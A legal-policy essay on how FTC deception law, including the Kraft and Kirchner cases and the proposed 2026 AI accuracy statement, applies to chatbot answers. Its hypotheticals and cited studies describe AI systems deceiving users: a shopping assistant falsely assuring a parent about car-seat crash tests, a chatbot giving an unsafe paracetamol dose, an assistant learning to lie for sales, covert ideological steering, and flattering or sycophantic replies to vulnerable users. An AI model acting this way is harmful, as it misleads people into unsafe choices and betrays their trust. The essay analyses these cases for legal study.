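Part of the reasoning is that businesses rarely pay to promote a feature if they think buyers don't care about it. A seller can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence, but that would be hard for the car-seat reply, which is both express and about a child's safety.

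A claim can be material even if it doesn't affect the decision to buy. The FTC brought a complaint against Volkswagen over inaccurate instructions for fitting an oil filter, which would affect people who already owned the car. The FTC also doesn't ask whether consumers' preferences are sensible, relying on *FTC v. Algoma Lumber* (1934), in which mills had sold a yellow pine as "California white pine". The Supreme Court held that buyers who ordered white pine were entitled to get it, even if they wanted it only because of fashion or ignorance.

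### Kraft's calcium claims

In the early 1980s, Kraft was losing customers to imitation cheese slices, which were advertised as cheaper than real cheese and just as nutritious. Kraft responded with advertisements about the milk in its Kraft Singles slices. The dispute that followed went to the Seventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, and Flaum (1992) wrote the opinion in *Kraft, Inc., Petitioner, v. Federal Trade Commission, Respondent*.

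In one Kraft television commercial, a mother admits she thought of buying imitation slices for her daughter. She says they use hardly any milk, but "Kraft has five ounces per slice", and she adds, "So her little bones get calcium they need to grow." Milk pours into a glass up to a five-ounce mark. Kraft did use five ounces of milk to make each slice, and the slices did contain plenty of calcium. But the milk lost about 30% of its calcium in processing, and most imitation slices contained roughly as much calcium as Kraft's.

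The FTC began with what the commercial conveyed and found two false implied claims: that a slice had as much calcium as five ounces of milk, and that it had more calcium than most imitation slices. It based the first on details such as the repeated "five ounces", the glass of milk, and the word "so", which links the milk to the calcium. It based the second on the phrase "hardly any" and a picture of an almost empty glass. The FTC found only the first claim in a companion advertisement, which showed children having their class photograph taken and never mentioned imitation slices.

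Kraft replied that its statements were literally true, and that no reasonable person would think a three-quarter-ounce slice contained five ounces of milk. Judge Flaum thought this missed the point, since reasonable people might well believe the slice had the calcium of five ounces of milk. The average consumer doesn't know that processing removes some of the calcium.

Kraft had also tried to correct the impression. In 1986 it changed "has five ounces" to "is made from five ounces", and in 1987 it added a line accurately stating that a slice had 70% of the calcium in five ounces of milk. The administrative judge who first heard the case still found the changes confusing, inconspicuous, and too weak to dispel the impression given by the rest of the advertisement.

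Kraft's main argument was that the commissioners should have to produce a survey whenever they alleged an implied claim. They had watched the advertisements and decided for themselves what viewers would infer, then checked the available surveys. Kraft said that five lawyers in Washington might see messages that ordinary shoppers don't. It also said that advertisers who couldn't predict the commissioners' findings would replace useful factual comparisons with vague, cheerful advertising.

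The court refused to require outside evidence, holding that the commissioners may rely on their own reasoning if an implied claim is reasonably clear from the advertisement itself. But Judge Flaum found a "compelling argument" in the academic literature that they should normally use outside evidence. His concession probably matters more for new kinds of message, which the commissioners have less experience judging.

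The parties then disagreed about materiality. The FTC relied on Kraft's own surveys, in which 71% of respondents rated calcium extremely or very important in their decision to buy the slices. Kraft objected that this showed only that people cared about calcium, when the question was whether they cared about getting 70% of the amount instead of 100%. It cited another survey, in which only 1.7% of respondents said they would stop buying the slices if they learned about the loss in processing.

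Kraft was right about what the FTC had to prove, but its survey tested for a much stronger effect. A claim about calcium might influence a buyer who would still keep buying the product after learning the truth. Expert witnesses agreed that consumers would prefer a slice with all the calcium to one with 70% of it. A television network, Kraft's own advertising agency and a consumer group had also warned the company about the advertisements, but an executive recommended leaving the wording alone because sales were growing. The FTC inferred from this that Kraft itself thought the claim sold cheese, and the court found the inference reasonable.

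### How intent dropped out

The FTC Act of 1914 originally forbade only "unfair methods of competition", so the agency had to treat false advertising as a wrong against honest rivals. Even then, it didn't have to prove fraud. In the white pine case, Justice Cardozo wrote that a practice could be unfair even if a court of law would not consider it fraudulent. He thought a seller committed a kind of fraud by keeping the profits of a misrepresentation, even one made innocently.

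In 1938 Congress added the ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", after the Supreme Court had held that the FTC must show harm to competition. The new words protected consumers directly and did not mention intent. Commissioner Michael Pertschuk later wrote for the FTC that under this law there was "no need to prove that the seller intended to mislead anyone". This was easier to accept because the agency's usual remedy was an order to stop making the claim, not a punishment for having made it.

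For decades, the usual test for deception was whether a claim had a "capacity or tendency to deceive". *Chrysler Corporation v. Federal Trade Commission* (D.C. Circuit, 1977) concerned two advertisements that seemed to report a magazine's finding that all of Chrysler's small cars had better fuel economy than all Chevrolet Novas. The administrative judge had found that the advertisements had this "capacity and tendency".

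James Miller, who became the FTC's chairman in 1981, wanted Congress to define deception in the FTC Act. Bailey (1982), in *Testimony of Commissioner Patricia P. Bailey*, told a Senate subcommittee that she, Pertschuk and David Clanton, then a majority of the five commissioners, opposed any narrowing of the standard. By October 1983 the membership had changed, and Miller issued the policy statement with only Bailey and Pertschuk dissenting.

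The new majority replaced "capacity" with "likely to mislead". In its first decision under the statement, against the seller of a fuel-saving valve for cars, it called the old formula "circular and therefore inadequate", as Preston and Richards report in *Consumer Miscomprehension as a Challenge to FTC Prosecutions of Deceptive Advertising* (1986). It had a point, because defining "deceptive" as "having a capacity to deceive" explains little.

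The dissenters worried more about whom the new wording would leave unprotected. Pertschuk said that under the older cases, the FTC could act if a claim would deceive even unsophisticated consumers, regardless of what an average or "reasonable" person would believe. A rule that protects people who act reasonably might fail to protect credulous people, whom dishonest sellers often target. The textbook chapter *Unfair Trade Practices and the Federal Trade Commission* reports that critics also thought the FTC would find it harder to prove that a claim was likely to mislead than that it could mislead. The argument continued into 1984, when the two dissenters sent Congress their own analysis of the law and Bailey discussed deceptive practices again before a House subcommittee (*Testimony of Commissioner Patricia P. Bailey*, 1984).

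The change seems to have mattered less than its critics feared. Preston and Richards expected the methods of measuring deception to stay the same. The rule on significant minorities still protects many people who misread a claim, and the rule on special audiences protects vulnerable groups that a seller targets. But a gullible person who misreads a message in an unusual way, and whom nobody has targeted, has less protection than before.

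The FTC doesn't have to prove intent, but intent can serve as evidence. If a seller meant to convey a particular meaning, the FTC presumes that it is reasonable for consumers to take that meaning. If the seller knew or should have known that a claim was false, the FTC presumes that the claim was material. A seller who makes a statement in order to deceive also can't defend it as puffery. Records showing that the retailer trained the selling assistant to give false assurances would make the case easier to prove, but the absence of such records wouldn't excuse the misinformed assistant's reply.

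### Where knowledge still matters

The FTC can get an order to stop a deceptive practice without showing what the company knew, but the company's state of mind may still affect how much the order covers. The FTC extended its order against Kraft from individually wrapped slices to all of the company's cheese and related products, partly because it thought the violation was serious and deliberate.

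Knowledge matters much more when the FTC seeks money. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the agency's main power to seek court injunctions does not allow it to obtain refunds for consumers, so Corpay faced an injunction but no repayment. The FTC can still seek refunds under Section 19 of the Act. If it relies on Section 5 alone, it must first obtain a final order against the company and then convince a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

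Civil penalties, which can exceed $50,000 per violation, also often depend on knowledge. A company that breaks a formal FTC rule on deceptive practices is liable if it actually knew the rule prohibited its conduct, or if the circumstances fairly imply that it knew. The FTC can also seek penalties from a company for a practice the agency has already condemned in a contested case against someone else, but only if the company actually knew the practice was unlawful. To establish this knowledge in advance, the FTC sometimes sends companies copies of its earlier decisions.

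The FTC must show an individual's knowledge to make him repay consumers, but knowledge also mattered in the Corpay case, where no repayment was at stake. The FTC sued the company and its chief executive, Ronald Clarke, and had to show that Clarke had authority over the practices and "some knowledge" of them. It did so on four of the five charges. The remaining charge concerned cards that Corpay advertised as "Fuel Only", although drivers could also use them to buy snacks and beer. Corpay's training materials called the name a "misnomer", and the court found the advertisements deceptive as a matter of law. But it sent the charge against Clarke back to the lower court because the FTC had not established his knowledge.

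Most states have consumer protection statutes that largely copy Section 5, and their courts often follow federal decisions. Some courts still use the older wording. South Carolina's have quoted the Fourth Circuit's *United States Retail Credit Ass'n, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (1962) for the rule that "a finding of a tendency to deceive and mislead will suffice". The main practical difference is that only the FTC can enforce Section 5, while many state statutes also let consumers sue. The parent who bought the car seat could therefore sue the retailer in many states, though unlike the FTC, she would often have to prove that the false assurance caused her a loss.

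## Who the reasonable user of a chatbot is

Almost any parent would take "passed every crash test" at face value, so the FTC could call that reply deceptive without deciding how sceptical a parent ought to be. Many chatbot answers are harder to judge because some users know that chatbots make things up and others don't, and the verdict can depend on which group the FTC treats as reasonable.

In American law, the reasonable consumer is an ordinary member of the group a message is aimed at, acting reasonably in the circumstances. This person need not be an expert or especially careful. American judges once assumed a much more gullible consumer. European law has a figure similar to the reasonable consumer, called the "average consumer".

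### From the credulous consumer to the reasonable one

Between 1934 and 1939 the cosmetics company Charles of the Ritz sold about $1 million worth of Rejuvenescence Cream, a foundation for make-up. Its advertisements promised skin with the "petal-like quality and texture of youth". Two doctors testified that no known treatment could do this, and the FTC ordered the company to drop the name. The company replied that no "straight-thinking person" would believe a cream could make them young again.

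Clark (1944) rejected this defence for the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *Charles of the Ritz Distributors Corp. v. Federal Trade Commission*. Quoting earlier cases, he wrote that the FTC Act protected the public, "that vast multitude which includes the ignorant, the unthinking and the credulous". Worldly people might see through the claim, but the FTC could require advertising clear enough that even fools would not be misled. Taken literally, this standard would make a seller liable for any misunderstanding, however strange.

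In *Heinz W. Kirchner*, the source of the Danish pastry example, the FTC (1963) still accepted a duty to protect gullible people but refused to take it to an "absurd extreme". A seller was not liable for an unreasonable misreading by "an insignificant and unrepresentative segment" of the people addressed.

Swim-Ezy was an inflatable rubber bladder that people wore under a bathing suit. The FTC excused the advertising claim "invisible" but not "unsinkable", because the device could lift a poor swimmer's hips and force the face under water. It also objected to the claim that poor swimmers would perform like champions. The commissioners reasoned that most people might discount that claim and still conclude that they could safely swim as far out as an expert. Similarly, a user may know that a chatbot isn't a doctor and still conclude that the dose it recommends is safe.

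*Kirchner* already contained the rule on special audiences, with children as its example. The 1983 policy statement added the elderly and the terminally ill, but the FTC said in a footnote that these categories were "merely examples" and that the facts of each case determine whether a group counts. The standard is still a reasonable member of the group, so the FTC protects a credulous reader if credulity is ordinary among the people the seller is addressing. Other credulous readers can't count on that protection.

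### What users believe and what they are entitled to believe

The commissioners added in *Kirchner* that when a seller claims a product is safe, buyers believe that someone has checked the claim in advance. They called this belief "reasonable and, we think, widespread". A survey could show whether the belief is widespread, but whether it is reasonable also depends on what buyers are entitled to expect of a seller.

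Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much paracetamol a healthy adult can take in a day, and it answers, "Up to 6 grams." The usual limit is 4 grams, and an overdose can damage the liver. A line below the answer reads, "This chatbot can make mistakes."

Suppose a survey finds that 40% of users would believe the answer despite the notice. The answer is deceptive if the reasonable user is defined by what users actually believe, because 40% is easily enough to count as a significant minority. But if the reasonable user is defined by what users are entitled to believe, the company can argue that it warned everyone about mistakes, and that nobody is entitled to rely on such a source for a drug dose without checking the packet. On this view, the 40% were careless and the answer isn't deceptive.

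The verdicts can also reverse. If nearly everyone had learned to ignore chatbots on medical questions, the answer would mislead few people. But a company that offers definite answers about medicines arguably entitles people to believe those answers, even if few people do.

The FTC's test combines the two ideas. A message must be likely to mislead people, so it isn't deceptive if hardly anyone draws a false conclusion from it, even if people would be entitled to. The people misled must also have interpreted the message reasonably. The dispute over the paracetamol answer is about how much a user can trust a chatbot and still count as reasonable.

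The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *FTC v. Standard Education Society* (1937) favours the trusting user. It held that citizens have no duty to suspect the honesty of people they do business with, and that laws protect "the trusting as well as the suspicious". The company could answer that its notice warns about accuracy, and that expecting people to heed such a warning is different from expecting them to suspect dishonesty. This is a fair point, but it assumes that the notice gives people a warning they can use.

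### How well users judge an answer

Researchers can test whether people can tell when to distrust a chatbot. For *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) recruited 301 people in the United States. They gave each participant 40 questions with a language model's answers and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct.

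In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 had answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. The researchers compared the participants' estimates with each model's internal confidence, the probability that the model itself assigned to its answer, which users don't normally see. They measured how far confidence departed from accuracy by the expected calibration error:

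$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

To calculate this, they sorted all $N$ estimates into $M$ bands, such as 80% to 90% confident. For each band $B_m$, they took the difference between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, then averaged the differences, giving more weight to bands with more estimates. If people are 90% confident in a band of answers and 60% are correct, that band has an error of 0.3.

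The participants' calibration error was much larger than the models'. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because they overestimated how reliable the answers were. They were also poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. They gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher estimate than a randomly chosen incorrect one only 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' internal confidence was higher for the correct answer 75% to 78% of the time. It therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed little of this to users.

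The study's design may have exaggerated the overconfidence. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, and the models answered only 50% to 63% correctly. People who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have looked overconfident on these questions. Newer models also make fewer errors on questions like these. But neither point explains why people had such trouble telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

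They also tended to follow the model. After seeing its answer to a multiple-choice question, participants chose the same one 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. Most of them knew little about the topics, as is often true of someone who asks a chatbot about a drug dose.

In the second experiment, 179 people read explanations that varied in length and began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The more doubtful wording lowered their confidence considerably. Longer explanations raised it without helping them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. A wrong dose would therefore probably be more convincing with three paragraphs of pharmacology than without them.

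Users may not recognise length as an influence. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, studied dark patterns in chatbots, which they define as manipulative or deceptive ways of interacting that steer people's beliefs or choices. Like the FTC, they don't require that anyone intended the effect. They showed 34 participants 11 scenarios, each with one manipulative reply and one neutral reply.

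Participants readily noticed false claims to authority, signs of a commercial agenda, intrusive questions and an overconfident tone. They often missed flattery, politeness and wordiness, or treated them as normal chatbot behaviour. People who were concentrating on a task, or who relied on AI and doubted their own judgement, were more likely to do this. Some participants recognised a manipulative reply and still preferred it because they found it comforting, convenient or entertaining.

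A sample of 34 is too small to estimate how many users would miss each tactic. The comparison with a neutral reply probably also made the tactics easier to spot than in ordinary use. Missing a tactic doesn't by itself make someone legally deceived, because for the FTC, flattery would count as deceptive only if it was likely to create a false belief that affects a consumer's choice, such as a belief that the chatbot had assessed a business plan on its merits.

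### What a warning can do

There is less evidence on general warnings. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) collected 378 ratings of passages of advice under different disclaimer conditions. Trust averaged 3.94 on a five-point scale, and the perceived likelihood that the information was correct averaged 4.04. Participants rated the disclaimers' influence on them at 3.25 on average, and their ratings varied widely.

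These averages suggest that people can find advice credible despite a disclaimer. They don't show how much more people would have trusted the same advice without one, and people are often poor judges of what has influenced them. Trust is also only part of the question. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) distinguishes scepticism about an answer from attempts to verify it and reliance on it. The notice about mistakes could make someone slightly doubt the 6-gram limit without making them look it up or take less.

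Even a disclaimer that directly contradicts a false impression may not remove it. Preston and Richards describe a case about a sweater labeled "Cashmora" and, in smaller print, "No cashmere". When interviewers asked what the sweater was made of, 22% of people said it contained cashmere. Some of them may never have noticed the label, so the survey is a poor test of the wording. But chatbot users could overlook a disclaimer in the same way.

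Unlike "No cashmere", the notice "can make mistakes" leaves users to work out which answers to doubt. Participants in the first experiment by Steyvers and colleagues were barely better than chance at this. The researchers then simulated a more specific warning by selecting the cases in which the wording of an explanation matched the model's internal confidence. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and distinguished better between correct and incorrect answers. Their own answers to the questions did not become more accurate, however, so better warnings may help people recognize when to look elsewhere without helping them answer correctly.

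The FTC also ordered Kirchner to put a warning right next to any claim that Swim-Ezy helped people float, stating that the device was not a life preserver and that people who couldn't swim should not use it in deep water. Kirchner wanted to put the warning in the package instead. Madden (1964) objected in the appeals court's opinion, *Heinz W. Kirchner, D.b.a. Universe Company, Petitioner, v. Federal Trade Commission, Respondent*, that buyers might not read the warning there, and that even if they did, they would already have paid for the device because of a claim that the warning contradicted.

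A chatbot's notice is better placed than a leaflet in a parcel, since users can see it as they read the answer. But it doesn't qualify the answer as the FTC's warning qualified Kirchner's claim. Showing that the chatbot usually gets doses right wouldn't help the company much either. Madden thought even if most people could float with a Swim-Ezy, the seller could not tell everyone they were unsinkable, because "the consequences to the sinkable users might be tragic".

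### Expectations that sellers create

A company can influence what its users reasonably expect. If it advertises a chatbot as an expert on health, more people will believe the paracetamol answer, and with better reason. It would be odd for the company then to rely on the notice about mistakes. Similarly, the FTC found that Listerine advertisements did not correct their false message by admitting that the mouthwash could not absolutely prevent colds and then promising fewer of them.

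Design can have the same effect as advertising. Shi and colleagues cite research in which human-like voices, first-person language and expressions of empathy made systems seem more accurate without changing the quality of their information. A company that adds these features may make its errors more believable without claiming anything about accuracy.

Expectations also come from other companies. In the Rejuvenescence case, a skin specialist testified that magazines and radio had conditioned the average woman with talk of "vitamins, hormones, and God knows what", so she might believe the cream was a modern miracle. Judge Clark treated this as a reason to find the name deceptive, although Charles of the Ritz was not responsible for all of that talk. By this reasoning, a small chatbot company could be liable for beliefs encouraged by its larger competitors' advertising. The company chose to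 offer its answers to people who held those beliefs, which is a reason to hold it liable even though this may seem harsh.

### Growing used to errors

Experience could also lower expectations. One factor the FTC considers is how familiar the public is with a product. In *Avalon Industries* (1974), an administrative judge wrote that anyone with "a common degree of familiarity with industrial civilization" would expect a package's size to bear a reasonable relation to its contents. Similarly, someone with ordinary familiarity with chatbots may expect them to invent some facts.

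The more often chatbots are wrong, the more easily companies can argue that no reasonable person believes a chatbot without checking. This gives companies an incentive to tolerate errors, because doing so for long enough could help lower the standard by which the FTC judges them.

Older cases give some protection against this. In the early 1940s, a federal appeals court rejected the argument that a misleading practice had become so common that it no longer deceived people in the trade. The court judged the practice from the prospective buyer's point of view instead. In the *Benrus Watch* case (1964), which Preston and Richards also discuss, the FTC objected to watches with price tickets that did not show the usual retail price. Only 14% of people surveyed thought watch prices were generally the same everywhere, but the FTC still found the tickets deceptive. It described the 14% as "entitled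 to protection" even if the other 86% knew better.

Applied to chatbots, *Benrus Watch* would protect people who haven't yet learned how often the answers are wrong, as long as there are enough of them. Even a user who knows that, say, one answer in twenty is false may have no reason to suspect the one about paracetamol. Users' familiarity with the errors works as a defence only if it changes what they believe about the particular answer. If it led them to check every dose before taking it, a wrong answer would mislead few of them, and the FTC would have less reason to intervene.

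### A message written for one person

The rule on special audiences assumes that a seller writes one message for many people, such as children watching a toy advertisement. A chatbot writes each reply for one person, and it may have a good deal of information about them. Someone who asks about paracetamol may have mentioned that she is lonely, or that she has cancer and her doctors have run out of treatments.

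American judges have long regarded sick people as easy to mislead. In *Belmont Laboratories v. Federal Trade Commission* (1939), the Third Circuit quoted the remark by William Howard Taft, the former president and chief justice, that there are "none so credulous as sufferers from disease". Sellers of patent medicines found such people by advertising to everyone and waiting for replies, whereas a chatbot can identify them from what they write and adjust its reply to them.

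Chatbots may be less reliable with these users. Shi and colleagues report an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training language models to be warmer and more empathetic made them more sycophantic and less reliable, especially when users expressed vulnerability. If this holds for commercial chatbots, an error rate averaged over all users would understate the risk to the people most likely to believe a false answer.

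The FTC's existing rules could cover these users. The 1983 statement judges a practice from the perspective of a particular group if the practice "affects or is directed primarily to" that group, and the groups it lists are only examples. A reply that a chatbot composes after a user has described her illness is directed to a sick person in a fairly literal sense. The reply could then reasonably be judged by how an ordinary seriously ill person would take it, even if the company offers the same chatbot to everyone.

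The FTC also cites an American Law Institute definition of materiality that takes more account of the individual listener. Under this definition, a fact is material if a reasonable person would think it important, or if the speaker knows that this listener is likely to think so "because of his or her own peculiarities". The second test fits a salesman who knows his customer, but it is less clear that a company "knows" what a user has told only its chatbot, since no employee may ever read the conversation.

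Taken to its conclusion, this approach would make every user a group of one. The reasonable user would be whoever was in the conversation, and the company would be liable for any misreading, including the kind *Kirchner* excluded. It seems better to define the group by something that many users disclose and that changes how people understand a reply, such as serious illness, loneliness or being a child. The same rule could also make the standard less protective. If the person asking about paracetamol had said she was a pharmacist, the FTC could judge the answer by what pharmacists know, and most of them would probably recognise that 6 grams was too much.

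## The FTC's application of the test to AI systems

Before the FTC can apply its test to a chatbot's answer about a drug dose or a car seat, it has to decide who is making the claim. With an advertisement, it is clearly the company, which writes the words and pays to publish them. But nobody at a chatbot company writes the chatbot's answers, and most of them are never read by anyone there.

### Whose claim is a chatbot's answer?

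Suppose a parent asks a general-purpose chatbot about a car seat, and the chatbot wrongly says the seat passed every crash test. The developer sells access to the chatbot, which it has advertised as reliable, but doesn't make or sell car seats. Perhaps the FTC should judge only that advertising. The false answer would then be evidence of how well the chatbot works, but weak evidence if thousands of its other answers were correct.

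The FTC could instead treat the chatbot's answer as the company's own statement. The company built the system, offered it to the public and charges for its replies, so it arguably speaks through the chatbot as a shop speaks through its staff. A single false answer about a child's safety could then be deceptive, however accurate the chatbot usually is. This approach suits a retailer's shopping assistant well, because the retailer is describing goods it wants to sell. It demands much more of the developer of a general-purpose chatbot, who would be responsible for claims about almost everything.

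Sometimes the output is better seen as text that the user requested. If the parent is selling her old car seat and tells the chatbot to write a listing that mentions perfect crash-test results, the listing doesn't mislead her. It may mislead the buyer, but she is making the claim, and the chatbot company has only supplied a tool for writing it.

### Cases about AI before 2026

In most of its AI cases, the FTC has judged the company's advertising. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called a "robot lawyer", and the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service's work was as good as a human lawyer's. Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the tool was right only 53% of the time on general-purpose text, because its developers had trained it on academic writing. The FTC issued final orders against DoNotPay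 in January 2025 and against Workado that August.

*Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (Sayyed, 2026) treats these as ordinary deception cases. Sayyed, who directed the FTC's Office of Policy Planning from 2018 to 2021, holds that a company that makes a specific, checkable claim about its AI without evidence is in the same position as any other advertiser. The FTC didn't have to show that any single output was deceptive. Workado's violation was claiming that its tool was 98% accurate, whether or not the tool ever wrongly flagged a student's work as written by a chatbot.

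In 2024, the FTC brought a case against Rytr, whose writing assistant could produce customer reviews. It alleged that a subscriber who typed in a few words would get a detailed review containing facts the subscriber had never supplied. The FTC was concerned that subscribers, whom Rytr had not misled about this, would post the reviews and mislead shoppers. It therefore treated the reviews as text that users had ordered, and Rytr as a company that supplied other people with the means to deceive.

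The FTC settled with Rytr over the dissent of Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner. In December 2025, with Ferguson as chairman, the FTC set the order aside, concluding that the complaint had not met the requirements of the FTC Act and that the order unduly burdened innovation. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had called for such a review, as the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner notes in *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive* (2026). The agency now seems unwilling to hold a company responsible for a general writing tool merely because some customers might misuse it.

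### The proposed statement of July 2026

The FTC then moved beyond specific advertising claims. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the agency to explain how Section 5 applies to AI models, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026). The order focused particularly on state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs" of their models. An earlier order had barred federal agencies from buying models that sacrifice accuracy to "ideological agendas".

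The FTC released its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* on 1 July 2026 and published it in the Federal Register on 7 July (91 FR 41638). Both sitting commissioners voted to publish it. The public had until 31 July to comment, and the statement was still a proposal at the end of August.

The FTC's argument starts from a promise that it thinks AI companies have made to their users, partly in words and partly by implication: that a system will try to give the best answer its technology and resources allow. As evidence, it cites marketing by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, including phrases such as "Meet your thinking partner" and "truth-seeking AI companion". It also points to the nature of the product, since people use a problem-solving tool to solve their problems. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State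 AI Laws* lists education, health, finance and personal relationships among the areas in which the FTC thinks consumers have learned to trust these systems.

In the FTC's view, a company breaks the promise if it steers its system towards an objective that users didn't ask for and wouldn't expect, without telling them. The main example is a developer who secretly trains a model to distort its answers to factual questions to correct what the developer believes are "historical injustices". Most of the examples are political, but the argument would apply equally to the selling assistant's hidden sales objective.

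The FTC argues that the promise is material because people rely on it when they decide which system suits their purpose. A company with a hidden agenda might get them to pay for a service that doesn't work as advertised, or to depend on answers that are worse than they need to be. Mondaq's *FTC Takes Aim At AI Accuracy* quotes the agency's view that motives for deceiving consumers are "irrelevant to the application of Section 5". The deception would be the same whether a developer was responding to public pressure, pursuing its own politics or obeying a state law.

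The FTC accepts that AI systems usually pursue several objectives at once and that users often expect this. It exempts limits that companies impose for cybersecurity, and refusals to produce speech that the First Amendment doesn't protect.

A company can also avoid liability by telling users what its system is for and making clear that it puts certain objectives ahead of what they request and expect. A sentence in the terms of service would not be enough, and neither would a single notice that later marketing obscured. The more the system departs from users' expectations, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure must be (Mondaq, *FTC Seeks Comment On AI Accuracy Policy Statement*, 2026). The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) that the draft leaves unclear whether it would be enough for a company to say, for example,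 that it designs its outputs to comply with the law, including laws against discrimination.

### Is there an implied promise?

Sayyed agrees that secret steering can deceive people but thinks the FTC has assumed most of what it needs to prove. "Meet your thinking partner" looks to him like puffery. He doesn't think the slogan's promise is clear enough for the commissioners to rely on their own reading, as they did in *Kraft*, so they would need surveys or similar evidence for each company. The FTC has instead taken slogans from several companies and found the same detailed promise in all of them.

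This is a good objection to the promise as the FTC words it, since few people who read "Like an expert in your pocket" would form a view about resource constraints. But the FTC could defend a more modest promise, based on the implied claim that a product is fit for its purpose. A person who buys a calculator assumes without being told that nobody has rigged it, and a chatbot user probably assumes that the company hasn't secretly trained it to give wrong answers to factual questions. That assumption would be enough to deal with the selling assistant, and the FTC could test it with a fairly simple survey.

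Sayyed also objects to how the FTC handles materiality. In a footnote to its 1983 policy, the agency promised "special caution" with implied claims that it doesn't presume to be material. Sayyed thinks the FTC should show that such a claim affects people's choices, especially if the alleged distortion appears only in answers on a few contested subjects. He adds that many chatbots are cheap and often used, and that competitors and researchers constantly compare them. The 1983 policy gives such products lower priority because dissatisfied customers can easily go elsewhere. That reasoning is less convincing for steering, since a customer who doesn't notice it has no reason to leave.

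### Where the 90% figure comes from

The FTC's main evidence about users is that they accept AI outputs without further fact-checking "over 90% of the time". Its footnote cites a March 2026 *Forbes* article whose headline attributes to Anthropic the finding that 91% of users do not fact-check AI. The article's source was probably Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* (2026), published the month before.

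Anthropic studied 9,830 conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in January. Another Claude model marked whether each of 11 behaviours, including checking facts, appeared in each conversation. The figure for fact-checking is therefore a share of conversations, and it doesn't measure how many users ever check an answer or how many outputs they accept. Some conversations would have contained little to check, and someone who asks for help with the layout of a web page isn't being careless if they never question a fact.

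The method could detect only checks that users mentioned in the chat. Anthropic warns that people may compare an answer with what they already know, or test it elsewhere, without telling Claude. A parent who read the answer about the car seat and then looked up the official crash-test results would have counted as someone who didn't check. In the same report, Anthropic found that users built on or refined earlier replies in 85.7% of conversations, rather than accepting the first reply and moving on. Leaving out very short chats probably raised that percentage, but it doesn't suggest that users accept whatever they read.

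The 90% figure is weak support for the FTC's claim about reliance, though the claim may well be right. Steyvers and colleagues provide better evidence because they could see what people did with the answers, and they found that people tended to follow the model. Sayyed also argues that relying on an answer doesn't show what people believe about the company's objectives, which would hold even if the 90% were exact. They may still expect the company to have balanced accuracy against safety, legality and tone.

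### Motive, design and honest error

The draft exempts hallucinations, but a company might still break the law by misrepresenting how often they occur. McDonald Hopkins's *The FTC Wants Your AI to Tell the Truth* describes the draft as covering only intentional decisions to train or configure a model for undisclosed ideological objectives.

The company's reasons are irrelevant, but it must have made a deliberate choice. The law of fraud has always separated motive from intent. In *Derry v Peek*, Lord Herschell also thought motive irrelevant, but he made liability depend on what the speaker believed. The FTC therefore can't show that its approach ignores intent just by pointing out that it ignores motive.

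The choice the draft requires is different from the guilty knowledge that fraud requires. A developer who trains a model to correct historical injustices may sincerely think the new answers are truer than the old ones. He would not be committing fraud, but under the draft he could still be deceiving his users, because they expected something else. Similarly, if a shopping assistant learns to lie because the retailer rewards it for sales, the FTC's reasoning seems to require only that the retailer chose sales as the objective and didn't tell users, even if nobody there chose the lie.

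The 1983 policy gives this approach some support. If a company promises that its system is designed to give the best answer, the promise is false only if the system is designed to do something else. The FTC has to know what the company designed the system to do, just as it has to know why a door-to-door salesman visited before it can say that he misrepresented the purpose of his visit. The FTC similarly acts against people who state opinions they don't honestly hold. In each case, the claim is partly about the speaker's aims or beliefs, so the FTC can examine them without adding intent to its test. On this view, hallucinations don't need a special exemption, because they don't break the promise.

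This defence depends on what consumers think they are being promised. The FTC takes the promise to be one of effort, and notes that AI companies claim only to "strive for" complete accuracy. But a user who sees an advertisement for "an expert in your pocket" may well expect expert answers, not just a sincere attempt at them. A hallucination would mislead that user as much as deliberate steering would, and a disclaimer in small print under the chat window probably wouldn't change what the user expects.

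The defence also works only for claims about the system. A retailer whose AI assistant guesses about crash tests is still making a safety claim without a reasonable basis. The retailer would be liable if a human employee guessed, so it would be odd to excuse it because a machine guessed instead. The draft doesn't have to lead to that result, because it addresses what companies that market AI systems promise their users. The 1983 policy supports the FTC's distinction for that kind of promise, but not a general rule that a hallucination can't be deceptive.

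The FTC has not treated technical limits as an excuse. Workado's tool performed badly because of how its developers had trained it, but the FTC still took action against the company for claiming 98% accuracy.

Errors caused by limited resources are also hard to distinguish in practice from errors caused by a hidden objective, because companies choose many of the limits on their systems. A developer could pay for a larger model, let its chatbot look up official records, or train it to indicate when an answer is uncertain. If the developer decides against these improvements to save money, the resulting errors might be attributed to limited resources. If it decides against them because confident answers keep people subscribing, the errors look more like the result of a hidden objective. The user would see the same false answer in both cases, so the FTC would need the company's training records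 and internal messages to tell them apart. It can usually do without such evidence in an advertising case.

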